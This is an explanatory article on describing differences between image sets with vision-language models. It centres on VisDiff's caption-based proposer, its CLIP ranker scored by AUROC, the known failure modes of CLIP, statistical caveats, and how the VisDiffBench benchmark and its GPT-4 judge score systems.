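# Describing differences between image sets with vision-language models

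## The task and the models it relies on

Set difference captioning is the task of writing a short description, in ordinary language, that is true more often of one set of images than of another. Researchers use it to compare sets too large to look through by hand, such as a dataset and its intended replacement, or the photographs a classifier gets right and those it gets wrong. *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) named the task and introduced VisDiff, the system that most later work extends or competes with.

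A description of the difference between two image sets has to fit most of the first set and exclude most of the second. In one pair from the benchmark, the first set holds 100 photographs that a web search returned for people riding racing horses, and the second holds 100 for people riding dressage horses (in dressage, horse and rider perform set movements in an arena). A good answer is "horse racing events". "People on horses" would be useless because it fits both sets equally well. An exact description of one photograph would be little better. A captioning model described one picture in the racing set as a cowboy on a bucking horse at a rodeo, but even if no dressage picture shows a rodeo, the word "rodeo" gives almost no information about the other 99 pictures in the racing set.

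### What counts as a difference

Call the two sets A and B. Truetsch, Hauser and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets*, call A the target set, the one the description should fit, and B the reference set, the one it is compared with. For a description y, let p_A(y) be the share of images in A of which y is true, and p_B(y) the share in B. The task is to find a y for which

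p_A(y) − p_B(y) > 0,

and preferably one for which the gap is large. Shares rather than counts matter here because the sets may differ in size. Suppose "horse racing events" is true of 90 of the racing pictures and 5 of the dressage pictures. The gap is then 0.85. For "people on horses" it is zero, and for "rodeo", true of a single picture in A, it is 0.01.

The last figure shows why the bare inequality is too weak. Almost any description will have slightly different frequencies in two large sets, so nearly everything would count as a difference in one direction or the other. In *LatentDiff*, Flora, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) therefore require a concept to be much more frequent in A than in B, though their definition sets no threshold. They also treat the two directions separately, which is necessary because what is typical of racing pictures differs from what is typical of dressage pictures.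 To find what is typical of the dressage pictures, one swaps the sets.

Even a wide gap does not guarantee a useful answer. Dunlap and colleagues compare photographs of dining tables from two datasets, where "birthday party" is a valid difference but "people posing for a picture" separates the sets better. A useful description must also be relevant, which cannot be judged from frequency. *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which deals with text, gives the example of student essays sorted by grade. The description "achieves higher scores" is true of the first group by construction and has the largest possible gap, but it is useless to someone who wants to know how the writing differs. The same can happen with images when a description only restates the rule by which someone sorted them.

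### Two neighbouring tasks

Image difference captioning, also known as change captioning, is an older computer vision task with a similar name. A system describes the change between two nearly identical images. *MinCU* (2026) is a recent benchmark for it. Spot-the-Diff, a common test collection, consists mostly of well-aligned frames from surveillance cameras. *Robust Change Captioning* (2019) criticises it because every pair contains a change, so a system never has to establish whether anything relevant happened.

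A photograph of a race and a photograph of a dressage test don't share a scene in which something could have changed. One could still compare every picture in A with every picture in B, but two sets of 100 already make 10,000 pairs, and most of the resulting sentences would describe the colour of a horse or the position of a fence. Truetsch and colleagues object that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the set size, and that somebody must still turn the separate descriptions into a statement about the sets.

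The other related task is describing a single set. *ImageSet2Text* (Riccio, Galati and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that summarises the visual elements common to most images in a collection, such as dark backgrounds and ruffled collars in a set of seventeenth-century portraits. This suits somebody who wants to know what a collection contains, but it is less suited to an audit. Truetsch and colleagues argue that without a reference, a description of driving data is either trivial ("there are cars") or too exhaustive to use, because the number of things it could mention grows with the size and variety of the data. A reference set limits the description to what is peculiar to the target.

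The choice of B also determines the right answer. If the dressage pictures in the horse example were replaced with pictures of motor racing, "horses" would go from a useless answer to an excellent one. Li, Tran and colleagues (2020) had noticed this dependence in image search, in *Context-Aware Group Captioning via Self-Attention and Contrastive Features*. Suppose somebody searches for "woman" and clicks on a few results that, compared with the rest, are best described as "woman with cowboy hat". The search engine could suggest that as the next query. They trained a network to write such descriptions, using groups of 5 target and 15 reference images. Because the description depends on B, it should not be read as a property of A by itself.

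### Captioning models and language models

Dunlap and colleagues split the task into two stages because no model of 2023 could reason reliably over thousands of images at once. *RadDiff* (2026), which adapts their method to chest X-rays, does the same for the same reason. In both methods, a proposer generates candidate descriptions from small random samples of the two sets, and a ranker then scores every candidate on all the images and ranks them. Each stage relies on models that other people trained for other purposes.

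Most of these are vision-language models, which take images and text together. The simplest kind to understand is a captioning model, which takes an image and produces a sentence. VisDiff uses a captioning model called BLIP-2. As *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) explains, BLIP-2's first component, the image encoder, turns the picture into a grid of numerical features, one for each patch. A small network, the Q-Former, condenses the grid into a short sequence of vectors. Another layer converts these vectors into the format in which a language model receives words and places them before the model's text. The language model then writes the caption. Training adjusts only the Q-Former and the conversion layer, leaving the image encoder and the language model unchanged. According to *BLIP-2* (2023), the training data contained 129 million images.

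A caption leaves out most of the detail in an image, and any later step that uses only captions loses that information. For one of the dressage photographs, the captioning model produced "a person is riding a black horse in an arena", which is accurate but doesn't mention dressage.

The next step uses a large language model, which is trained on text to continue text. The model is given twenty captions from each set and instructed to list concepts more likely to hold for the first set. It can generalise from jockeys in one caption and a green field in another to "horse racing events", even if no caption contains that phrase. It can also generalise wrongly or reflect an accident of the sample, since twenty images are few and might include an atypical one, such as a rodeo. A second stage therefore checks each description against every image, which requires a method that takes little compute.

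### CLIP and cosine similarity

CLIP provides that check. Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI trained it on 400 million images from the internet, each paired with its accompanying text (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). Its image encoder and text encoder output vectors of the same length, so a picture and a sentence become points in one space. In an example from the general text *Generative Models* (2026), the vector for the phrase "a photo of a cat" lies close to the vector for a photograph of a cat.

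The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For an image vector e_x and a text vector e_y it is

cos(e_x, e_y) = (e_x · e_y) / (‖e_x‖ ‖e_y‖),

that is, the dot product divided by the product of the lengths. Vectors that point the same way give 1, vectors at right angles 0, and opposite vectors −1.

Training creates the common space using batches of N images and their N texts. Of the N² possible image-text pairs in a batch, N are correct. Training adjusts both encoders to raise the cosine similarity of the correct pairs and lower that of the other N² − N. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768, so each step involved about a billion pairs. They had first tried to train a model to predict the exact words that accompany an image, but abandoned this because it was too slow. Matching a text to its image is an easier problem, and it was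 enough to produce a model that can score any image against any sentence, including sentences not specified in advance, as a ranker must.

However, cosine similarity is continuous, with no natural threshold above which a description counts as true. Riccio and colleagues note that a raw similarity, with nothing to compare it to, gives no clear criterion for accepting a hypothesis.

### AUROC

VisDiff avoids this problem by using only the order of the scores. For a given description, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen image from A scores higher than a randomly chosen image from B, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means every image in A outscores every image in B, and 0.5 means no separation. Suppose three racing pictures have similarities of 0.30, 0.27 and 0.22 to "horse racing events", and three dressage pictures have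 similarities of 0.25, 0.20 and 0.18. The racing picture scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

There is a simple connection with the definition of the task. If the scores were perfect, 1 where the description is true and 0 where it is false, then

AUROC = ½ + ½ (p_A − p_B).

The imagined figures for "horse racing events", 0.90 and 0.05, would give 0.925. A description true of 5% of A and none of B would give only 0.525, even with a faultless scorer. A low value can therefore result from a false description or from a true one that applies to a small minority of A, and we cannot tell which from the value alone.

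With real CLIP scores, the formula holds only loosely, so a false description can also score well. A high AUROC shows that the similarities separate the two sets, but not that the description is true. If CLIP happened to place "horse racing events" near any picture with a lot of grass, the description would score well on a set of meadow pictures.

### From text to images

The division of labour between proposer and ranker comes from work on text. In *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) gave the language model GPT-3 five samples from each of two collections and had it complete a sentence on how the second group differs from the first. Repeating this with different samples yielded 60 candidate descriptions. A second model, the verifier, then compared 400 random pairs of texts, one from each collection, to predict which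 text each candidate applied to more. A candidate's score was the share of pairs in which the verifier chose the text from the second collection, which is effectively AUROC. The paper defines these comparisons by human judgement, so one text is "more positive" than another if most crowdworkers consider it so. The verifier only approximates their answer.

Zhong and colleagues tested the scheme on 54 text classification tasks for which people had already described the positive class. A smaller GPT-3 without special training or a verifier came close to the human description in 7% of the tasks. Training it for this purpose and adding a verifier raised this to 61%, and using a larger GPT-3 raised it to 76%. In some of the remaining disagreements, the system's description was accurate. For example, several papers had used one well-known dataset to test how well subjective sentences could be told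 from objective ones. The system described the two classes as quotations from film reviews and plot summaries of films. When Zhong and colleagues reread the original paper, they found that its authors had built the dataset from these two sources.

The 2023 paper added the user's goal to the input, for instance "comparing the side effects of drug A and drug B", which made the proposed differences relevant 31% more often on a collection of open-ended problems. It also introduced a data split borrowed from ordinary machine learning. The system works on one half of the data, and evaluators check its findings on the other half to avoid accepting patterns peculiar to the samples it used. Zhong and colleagues warn that the method finds correlations, not causes.

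The earlier paper had suggested extending the idea to vision. GSCLIP, also from 2022, applied it to images using a list of descriptions fixed in advance. VisDiff, which shares two authors with the text papers, let a language model write the descriptions freely.

### Uses in auditing

A user poses an audit question to such a system by choosing how to split the images. One common split is used to study dataset shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. The new images form the target set and the old ones the reference set, and the description may suggest why the model does worse on the new images. Another common split, used for image generators, separates images by model. The user gives two versions the same prompts and compares the outputs, and the description may reveal a tendency in one version's colour or composition that the prompts didn't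 specify.

The remaining use is to find what a classifier's errors have in common. The misclassified images form the target set and the correctly classified ones form the reference set. A subgroup of the data that shares a feature and on which the model does unusually badly is called a slice. The cause is often a spurious correlation in the training data between the label and a feature that doesn't define it, such as a water background in images of waterbirds. A description can point to such a feature, but only an experiment can show that the classifier depends on it. In a small experiment on text, Zhong and colleagues followed up their system's report that the spam messages in a popular dataset contained more hyperlinks. They took a classifier trained on that dataset and tested it on ten of their own research messages that contained links. It labelled all ten as spam, but none of them after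 the links were removed.

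## VisDiff step by step

VisDiff returns a ranked list of short phrases, each with an AUROC. Dunlap and colleagues used only existing models and contributed the prompts, the sampling and the method for turning scores into a ranking.

### The proposer

VisDiff starts each run by randomly sampling 20 images from A and 20 from B. BLIP-2 captions each image with the prompt "Describe this image in detail", and a simple filter discards captions that only repeat words. VisDiff then gives GPT-4 the captions, labelled by group, and prompts it to list ten distinct concepts that are more likely to be true of group A.

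Much of the prompt specifies the form of the answer. Each concept has to read like a caption, so GPT-4 should write "baby animals" instead of "presence of baby animals", and "realistic images" instead of "more realistic images". This is because CLIP, in the next stage, compares a text with one image at a time, and a comparison between sets, such as "more realistic", doesn't make sense for a single image. The prompt also rules out lists of examples in brackets and remarks about the captions themselves. Its sample answers include "low quality" and "cars from a side view", which show that concepts can describe style and viewpoint as well as objects.

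The proposer repeats this for three rounds with fresh samples and pools the results, which gives up to 30 candidates. *RadDiff* also samples 20 X-rays per set. As Dunlap and colleagues describe it, VisDiff captions at most 120 images, however large the sets are, although Flora and colleagues criticise it for resource-intensive captioning of every image. Only the ranker has to process every image in both sets.

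### The ranker

The ranker is ViT-bigG-14, a large model from OpenCLIP, which is an open reimplementation of CLIP. VisDiff orders the candidates by the AUROC of the ranker's similarity scores.

In the earlier example, three racing pictures had similarities of 0.30, 0.27 and 0.22, three dressage pictures had 0.25, 0.20 and 0.18, and the AUROC was 8/9, or 0.89. One could instead subtract the mean dressage score from the mean racing score, which gives about 0.05. If the top score were 0.50 instead of 0.30, this difference would more than double, to about 0.12. The AUROC would stay at 0.89 because the order of the images would not change.

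VisDiff also drops every candidate that fails a t-test at the 0.05 level. The test compares the gap between the two mean similarities with the spread of the scores. A candidate passes if a gap that large would occur less than 5% of the time between two sets drawn from the same source.

Using CLIP reduces the computation at this stage. For M candidates and N images, an encoder has to run M + N times, and each of the MN similarities is then a single dot product. A model that answers a question about an image has to run again for every combination of image and candidate, or MN times. With 30 candidates and 10,000 images, CLIP needs 10,030 runs and the question-answering model needs 300,000. Dunlap and colleagues write the two complexities as O(M+N) and O(MN). They also found that a larger pool of candidates was more likely to contain the right answer, and since N is usually much larger than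 M, enlarging the pool adds almost no computation with CLIP.

### The rejected designs

Dunlap and colleagues tried two other proposers. One pasted the 40 images into a single picture of four rows and ten columns and asked a vision-language model how the top half differed from the bottom half. With LLaVA-1.5, an open model, this worked well only for obvious differences. With GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, it performed nearly as well as the caption-based proposer but cost more. They attribute this method's weakness on subtle differences to the detail lost in shrinking 40 pictures to fit one grid, which is a problem with the grid rather than with showing the model images directly.

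The other proposer averaged BLIP-2's image vectors for each sample, subtracted B's average from A's, and used BLIP-2's language model to turn the result into text. This works when A has a property that B lacks. For example, subtracting ordinary pictures from clip art leaves something like "clip art". The method fails when the sets contain different things of the same kind, because "cat" minus "dog" does not correspond to any concept.

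The two rejected rankers gave yes/no answers. In one, LLaVA-1.5 looked at each image and answered whether it contained the candidate. In the other, Vicuna-1.5, an open language model, answered the same question from a BLIP-2 caption. Each candidate's score was the share of yes answers in A minus the share in B. This score estimates p_A − p_B directly, so it is closer than AUROC to the definition of the task. However, both rankers put the right description first less often than CLIP did, and the caption-based one did worst. Dunlap and colleagues attribute CLIP's advantage to its continuous scores, which can separate a clear case from a marginal one. But their comparison changed both the model and the type of score, so part of the gap may reflect wrong answers from LLaVA-1.5.

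### Rare traits

The formula that links AUROC to the two shares follows from counting pairs. Let a trait occur in a share a of A and a share b of B, and let a perfect detector give 1 to every image with the trait and 0 to every other image. Draw one image from each set. With probability a(1 − b), only the image from A has the trait, and A wins. With probability ab + (1 − a)(1 − b), both images have it or neither does, and the tie counts half. Adding these gives

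AUROC = a(1 − b) + ½[ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)] = ½ + ½(a − b).

If a trait appears in 5% of A and none of B, using continuous scores doesn't by itself raise its AUROC above 0.525. Even if CLIP scores every image with the trait above all of B, the other 95% of A still score higher than B's images in only half of their comparisons, so the AUROC is again 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.525.

In two hypothetical sets of street photographs, wheelchair users appear in 5% of A and none of B, while the sky is overcast in 60% of A and 45% of B. With perfect detection of both traits, "overcast sky" scores 0.575 and ranks above "a person in a wheelchair", although the wheelchair difference may matter far more to someone auditing a pedestrian detector. The wheelchair difference still passes the t-test, since five against none gives a p-value of about 0.025 with 100 images per set, and larger sets make it easier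 to pass. It therefore stays on the list, but probably too low for most users to read that far.

A trait that appears in only 5% of a set's images may not get onto GPT-4's list of proposed differences. A sample of 20 images contains one such image on average, but about 36% of samples contain none, and only about 8% contain three or more. Over three rounds, the chance of missing the trait completely falls to 5%, but GPT-4 has little reason to propose a trait that appears in only one caption out of twenty.

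Flora and colleagues tested VisDiff on differences of this kind. They took photographs of, for example, dogs, and added dogs with surfboards to one set and dogs with motorcycles to the other, so that the distinguishing images made up between about 5% and 50% of the whole. They then measured how similar each description was in meaning to the known answer. VisDiff averaged 0.298, while their own method, which compares image features across the full sets, averaged 0.548. Their method also ran faster, taking 0.96 hours compared with 5.4 for VisDiff. VisDiff tended to do worse as the trait became rarer, but the evidence for this trend is weak because there were only 15 pairs in each of six categories, and one category showed the opposite trend.

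They blame the random sampling. As evidence, they test a variant of their method that trains a small classifier to tell the sets apart, captions only the ten most characteristic images of each, and has GPT-5-mini compare the captions. It averaged 0.468 and did no worse on rarer traits. But this variant also drops the CLIP ranker, so it's unclear from this result how much of VisDiff's difficulty comes from the sampling and how much from AUROC.

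### Ablations

An ablation removes or replaces one part of a system to see how much that part contributes. Dunlap and colleagues ran their ablations on pairs of image sets with known answers, divided into groups of 50 that they call easy, medium and hard. An LLM judge, GPT-4, scores each description 1 if it matches the known answer, 0.5 if it partially matches and 0 otherwise. Acc@1 is the average score of the top description, and Acc@5 is the average of the best score among the top five.

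| Variant | Easy, Acc@1 | Medium, Acc@1 | Hard, Acc@1 | Hard, Acc@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisDiff | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| No ranker | – | – | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Long captions from LLaVA-1.5 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| GPT-3.5 instead of GPT-4 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Ranking by p-value | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Ranking by difference in means | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.76 |

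Each column covers 50 pairs, so one more correct answer raises the score by 0.02. Separate runs of the unchanged algorithm on the hard pairs averaged 0.63, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 are not meaningful.

The ranker improves the results less than its place in the design might suggest. Without it, GPT-4's first candidate already scores 0.54 on the hard pairs. The ranker improves Acc@5 more, by moving up good candidates that GPT-4 had listed further down.

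The captions make a bigger difference. LLaVA-1.5 writes about 391 characters per image and BLIP-2 about 41. Dunlap and colleagues call the resulting performance similar, which is fair for the easy and medium pairs. On the hard pairs, though, the long captions lower accuracy by 0.10 at both cut-offs, a larger drop in Acc@1 than removing the ranker causes. The researchers suggest that the short captions may do better because they are concise, though one would expect subtle differences to need more detail.

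They also conclude from comparing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 that stronger reasoning is important. The table supports this for the easy and medium pairs, but Acc@1 differs by only 0.01 on the hard pairs, where reasoning should matter most. On 37 further pairs, which mostly differ in style, GPT-3.5 scored 0.85 and GPT-4 scored 0.78. Flora and colleagues have since rerun VisDiff with GPT-5-mini as the proposer, but they scored the output by text similarity, so their figures do not show whether the newer model helps.

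Dunlap and colleagues also used tests on the hard pairs to choose the sample size and the number of rounds. Accuracy rose with the number of captions up to 20 per set and then fell, which they attribute to language models' tendency to lose information in the middle of a long input. More rounds helped, but there was little gain after the third. Both settings were chosen on the same 50 pairs used for the main result, so the figure of 0.61 is probably a little too high.

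### Errors from the captions

In one of the hard pairs, A shows cupcakes topped with buttercream and B shows cupcakes topped with fondant, a smooth sugar paste. BLIP-2's captions were too general to mention the topping, and VisDiff's best answer was "Cupcakes with coffee frosting". The ranker could not correct this, since it only orders the candidates it receives. Dunlap and colleagues expect that captioning prompts tailored to the subject would help, but to write one, the user must know roughly where the difference lies, which is often what they want to find out.

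Another pair compares two styles of bonsai tree. The top answer was "Repetition of 'bonsai' in the caption", although the prompt forbids GPT-4 to comment on captions. The phrase doesn't describe the images, but its CLIP scores still separated the two sets with an AUROC of 0.74. With 100 images in each set, chance is very unlikely to produce a value that high, and the phrase passed the t-test. Something in the phrase made CLIP score it as closer to one style of bonsai than to the other.

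### Errors from CLIP

Dunlap and colleagues report that descriptions such as "a plant to the left of the couch" often rank too low because CLIP handles position poorly. *Discarded or Unreachable?* (Mostajabdaveh and Zhou, 2026) found the same weakness in ten image-text encoders, including a CLIP trained on LAION-2B, the web dataset used to train VisDiff's ranker, and three sizes of the newer SigLIP 2. Each encoder had to choose between a photograph of two objects and its mirror image to match a caption that stated which object was on the left. After correction for a general preference for unmirrored photographs, the encoders chose correctly between 47% and 51% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.

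The image vectors do contain information about left and right. When they trained a simple classifier on the part of the vector that changes under mirroring, it told left from right in 77% to 99% of cases. They then searched a million captions for any wording that would let the ordinary similarity score use this information, and found one for only one of the ten encoders. GPT-4 is therefore unlikely to make a left-right difference detectable by phrasing it better. A different score can work. One that they computed from the features of individual image patches raised accuracy in an image search from about 0.52 to between 0.81 and 0.96.

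Generative models also do better here. *Readout Blindness* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested models on pairs of captions with opposite left-right relations. CLIP and SigLIP 2 both scored about 50%, again no better than guessing. Qwen3.6, a model that generates text, reached 75% when scored by comparing the probabilities it assigned to the answers. A ranker that queries a current generative model could judge some differences that CLIP cannot, but it would need MN runs.

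The closest evidence on counting and negation comes from *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026), which tested OpenCLIP models trained on LAION, the same family as VisDiff's ranker. The models picked the right number from two to ten in 43% to 64% of cases, against 11% by chance, though the test images come from LAION, which may inflate the scores. On negation, the models were given four captions of the form "a photo of a [object name] that is not [attribute]", only one of which was true. They chose correctly in 11.5% to 13.2% of cases, below the 25% expected by chance. A model that ignores the word "not" would tend to choose the false captions, because those name attributes visible in the image.

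Kamath and colleagues trace these failures to the training captions, which seldom mention what is absent or which object is on the left. Larger models and more data improved counting but barely affected negation and did not help with position. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also reports that CLIP gives "a dog on the grass" and "a dog not on the grass" almost the same vector.

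VisDiff can therefore attribute an absence to the wrong set. If A contains fewer people than B, "a street without people" describes A well, but CLIP will score it much like "a street with people", so its AUROC will fall below 0.5. The user can avoid this by swapping the sets and looking for "people" as a description of B. Swapping doesn't help with differences in position, because both directions score at chance.

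Dunlap and colleagues note that small changes in phrasing can also shift CLIP similarities considerably, so two candidates with the same meaning may rank far apart. The order of closely ranked candidates is therefore weak evidence of which is more often true.

Finally, VisDiff can rank overly specific descriptions too highly. For birds in flight against aeroplanes in flight, its top answer was "Images of seagulls in flight", with an AUROC of 0.99, ahead of the more accurate "birds in flight". Dunlap and colleagues attribute this to a few outlier images with extreme similarity scores. That is doubtful, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, and an extreme score left it unchanged in the six-image example. A simpler explanation is that any bird resembles a seagull more than an aeroplane does, so a photograph of a goose can outscore every aeroplane on "seagulls in flight" even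 though it shows no seagulls. If CLIP detected seagulls perfectly, an AUROC of 0.99 would require seagulls in at least 98% of the bird pictures.

### Thirty tests on the same images

VisDiff tests up to 30 candidates at the 0.05 level, and Dunlap and colleagues mention no correction for the number of tests. If the two sets came from the same source, 1.5 of 30 candidates would pass on average, and if the tests were also independent, the chance that at least one passes would be 79%. Many candidates are near-paraphrases of each other, which lowers this chance but not the average.

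The researchers did test a case with no true difference by swapping half the images between A and B, so that both sets held the same mixture. Accuracy fell almost to zero, which they regard as expected because the filter removes invalid differences. But accuracy only measures agreement with the original answer, so a spurious description of something else would also score zero. The experiment therefore does not show how many false candidates passed the filter.

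The second statistical problem is that the ranker tests candidates on sets that include the images used to propose them. Suppose a trait is equally common, at 10%, in the sources of A and B. By chance, 6 of the 20 images sampled from A have it and none of the 20 from B do, so GPT-4 proposes it. Of the other 80 images in each set, 8 have the trait. The ranker then finds it in 14% of A and 8% of B, but would find no gap if it tested only the 80 images in each set that weren't used for the proposal.

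This matters less for larger sets. With 100 images per set, as in the pairs used for the ablations, three independent rounds draw on about half of each set, while with a million images the overlap is negligible. It matters only if the images are a sample of something larger, such as everything a generator might produce. Somebody interested only in these particular images can count how many fit the description and needs no significance test. When Dunlap and colleagues compared two image generators, they did check the proposed differences on images made from new prompts, but this check is not part of the standard algorithm.

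Both problems have known remedies. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026), which compares the outputs of text models, tests its hypotheses on held-out data. It uses a one-sided Mann–Whitney U test, which suits AUROC because U is the number of pairs in which the image from A scores higher, and AUROC is U divided by the total number of pairs. For the six similarities above, U is 8 and AUROC is 0.89. Two of the 20 ways to divide six ranked images into two groups of three give a U of at least 8, so the p-value is 0.10, and six images are too few for this AUROC to be strong evidence.

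The same work corrects for the number of hypotheses with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th value is at most kq/m, and accepts the first k hypotheses. The procedure aims to keep the expected share of false findings below q. With 30 candidates and q = 0.05, a single hypothesis is accepted on its own only if its p-value is below about 0.0017, while ten can be accepted together if the tenth-smallest p-value is below about 0.017. Applying this to VisDiff would take a few lines of code and a random split of the images.

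Zhong and colleagues had already used both safeguards for text in a 2023 paper, and their results show how many hypotheses a second check can remove. They generated 60 hypotheses per problem and had a language model filter them at a threshold of 0.001, fifty times stricter than VisDiff's. From the hypotheses that passed, they picked 21 that were relevant and looked likely to hold up, and paid crowdworkers to judge each one on fewer than 200 held-out texts. Thirteen of the 21 remained after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction at 10%. Some of the other eight may be true differences too small to establish with so few texts. The filtering model also overestimated the differences that did hold up. Its estimate of the gap was more than twice the human one for four of the five that the paper presents in detail.

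## VisDiffBench and what its scores measure

The accuracy figures in the previous section come from VisDiffBench, a collection of 187 pairs of image sets that Dunlap and colleagues built to test VisDiff. Each pair has a label, a short description of what is typical of A but not of B. A system scores well on a pair if one of its highest-ranked descriptions means the same as the label.

### The 187 pairs

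The researchers built 150 of the pairs, a subset called PairedImageSets, from sentences. They asked GPT-4 for pairs of sentences at three levels of difficulty and told it to include only one difference per pair. Easy pairs contrast broad categories, such as dogs and cats playing in a park. Medium pairs contrast narrower ones, such as SUVs and sedans on a road. Hard pairs are meant to be subtle, such as people practising yoga in the mountains and people meditating there. The researchers then adjusted the levels by hand, searched for each sentence on Bing and kept the top 100 images. Each level has 50 pairs, and the label for each pair is the sentence for set A.

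GPT-4 did not always limit a pair to one difference. For example, "men playing basketball" and "women playing volleyball" differ in both sex and sport. The difficulty levels are also inconsistent. The hard group includes vinyl records against CDs and fedoras against baseball caps, which most people would find easier to tell apart than the pine and oak trees in the easy group.

The other 37 pairs have 500 images per set and come from two variants of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs labelled by the object they show. ImageNet-R contains artistic versions of 200 ImageNet classes, and each of its 14 categories, such as cartoons, origami and tattoos, provides one target set. ImageNet* contains synthetic versions of ImageNet images in 23 styles or settings, such as "oil painting", "at dusk" and "in the fog". The reference set is always a sample of ordinary ImageNet photographs. Dunlap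 and colleagues report the results for these 37 pairs together.

To check the labels, Dunlap and colleagues collected three human annotations for each of the 187 pairs. The annotators first looked at the images and wrote up to five differences, usually one or two. They then saw the label and answered questions about it. On average, they judged 96% of the labels correct and 93% the best description of the difference, and said 76% matched a difference they had already written. They agreed with one another less often on whether the label matched (75%) than on whether it was correct (93%) or the best description (87%).

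The researchers treat the 76% as an indication of human performance. VisDiff's average over all 187 pairs, weighted by the size of each group, is about 0.75 for its top description and 0.90 for the best of its top five. These scores can't show whether VisDiff matches or beats people, because the two were graded differently. The annotators decided for themselves whether their descriptions matched the label, and any of their descriptions could count, while VisDiff's scores come from GPT-4 and include half credit. The human figure does show that a person looking at the images often fails to name the labelled difference. Some pairs, such as Gothic and Modernist architecture, require specialist vocabulary, and Dunlap and colleagues report that models do better than people on some of these.

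### Half credit and the LLM judge

The judge, GPT-4, receives the sentences for A and B and one proposed description, but no images. It gives half credit when a description fits A better than B but is broader or narrower than the label. In the prompt's example, A shows dogs in the snow and B shows dogs next to cats. "Dogs in winter time" gets full credit, while "animals in the snow" is too broad and "golden retrievers on a ski slope" is too narrow, so each gets half credit.

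If the judge gives a pair's top five descriptions 0.5, 0, 1, 0 and 0, the pair contributes 0.5 to Acc@1 and 1 to Acc@5. VisDiff's Acc@1 of 0.61 on the 50 hard pairs includes half credit for partial matches, so it doesn't mean that VisDiff identified 61% of the differences, although Dunlap and colleagues describe it that way. The score equals 30.5 points out of 50, which could come from 30 full matches and one partial match, or from 11 full matches and 39 partial ones.

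To validate the judge, four people each scored the same 200 proposed descriptions from PairedImageSets. GPT-4's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.80 with the average human score, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. The correlation was 0.14 for BLEU-4, a standard captioning measure that counts shared sequences of up to four words. Word overlap is a poor guide here because "dogs in winter time" and "dogs in the snow" mean almost the same thing but share only the words "dogs in". GPT-3.5 reached 0.62, so the choice of language model also matters.

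Truetsch and colleagues later checked a different judge, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, against human scores for more than 1,000 descriptions on VisDiffBench. The model's score matched the human's in 80.3% of cases, and the mean absolute error was 0.104. If all the disagreements had been by half a point, the error would have been 0.0985. The small excess implies that one gave full credit and the other none in only about 1% of cases, so most disagreements were about whether a description deserved half credit.

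The published examples show the same problem with GPT-4. It gave "Green apples" only half credit against the label "Green apples in a basket", which Dunlap and colleagues consider a mistake because the reference set showed red apples in a basket. It gave "penguins standing together" full credit against "Penguins in the snow", but "Images of seagulls in flight" only half credit against "Birds flying in the sky". Such errors may partly cancel out over 50 pairs, but they are more of a problem when comparing two systems if one tends to write more specific descriptions than the other.

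GPT-4 also wrote the sentence pairs and serves as VisDiff's proposer, so it may readily propose the kinds of contrast it wrote into the benchmark. Any such advantage is limited on the hard pairs, where GPT-3.5 scored almost the same in an ablation. GPT-4's lead on the easy and medium pairs could come from better reasoning or from a bias toward its own kind of contrast.

### Results by proposer and ranker

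Dunlap and colleagues tested six combinations of proposer and ranker. The last row is VisDiff.

| Proposer | Ranker | ImageNet pairs, Acc@1 | Easy, Acc@1 | Medium, Acc@1 | Hard, Acc@1 | Hard, Acc@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged BLIP-2 image vectors | CLIP | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Image grid, LLaVA-1.5 | CLIP | 0.27 | 0.71 | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| BLIP-2 captions, GPT-4 | Vicuna-1.5 on captions | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
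| BLIP-2 captions, GPT-4 | LLaVA-1.5 on images | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Image grid, GPT-4V | CLIP | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| BLIP-2 captions, GPT-4 | CLIP | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.80 |

The VisDiff paper reports that its caption-based proposer beats the image-based and feature-based ones by a large margin on every subset. It does beat the LLaVA-1.5 grid by a large margin on every subset, and the averaged image vectors on PairedImageSets, but not GPT-4V. At Acc@1, GPT-4V leads VisDiff by 0.08 on the ImageNet pairs and 0.07 on the easy pairs, ties on the medium pairs and trails by 0.04 on the hard ones. Averaged over all 187 pairs, GPT-4V scores about 0.78 and VisDiff about 0.75. At Acc@5, VisDiff is slightly ahead, with 0.90 against 0.88.

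VisDiff's lead of 0.04 on the hard pairs amounts to two points out of 50. If we treat the 50 pairs as a random sample of possible hard pairs, the standard error of each score is up to about 0.07. Running both systems on the same pairs makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but replacing a few pairs could still reverse the order. The researchers also used the hard pairs to choose the number of captions per sample, which may have favoured the caption-based proposer on the one subset where it leads at Acc@1. Its lower cost is a better reason for choosing it. The case for captions has weakened further since then, because Truetsch and colleagues found about the same accuracy for both approaches on driving images, using a newer model that accepts many images without a grid.

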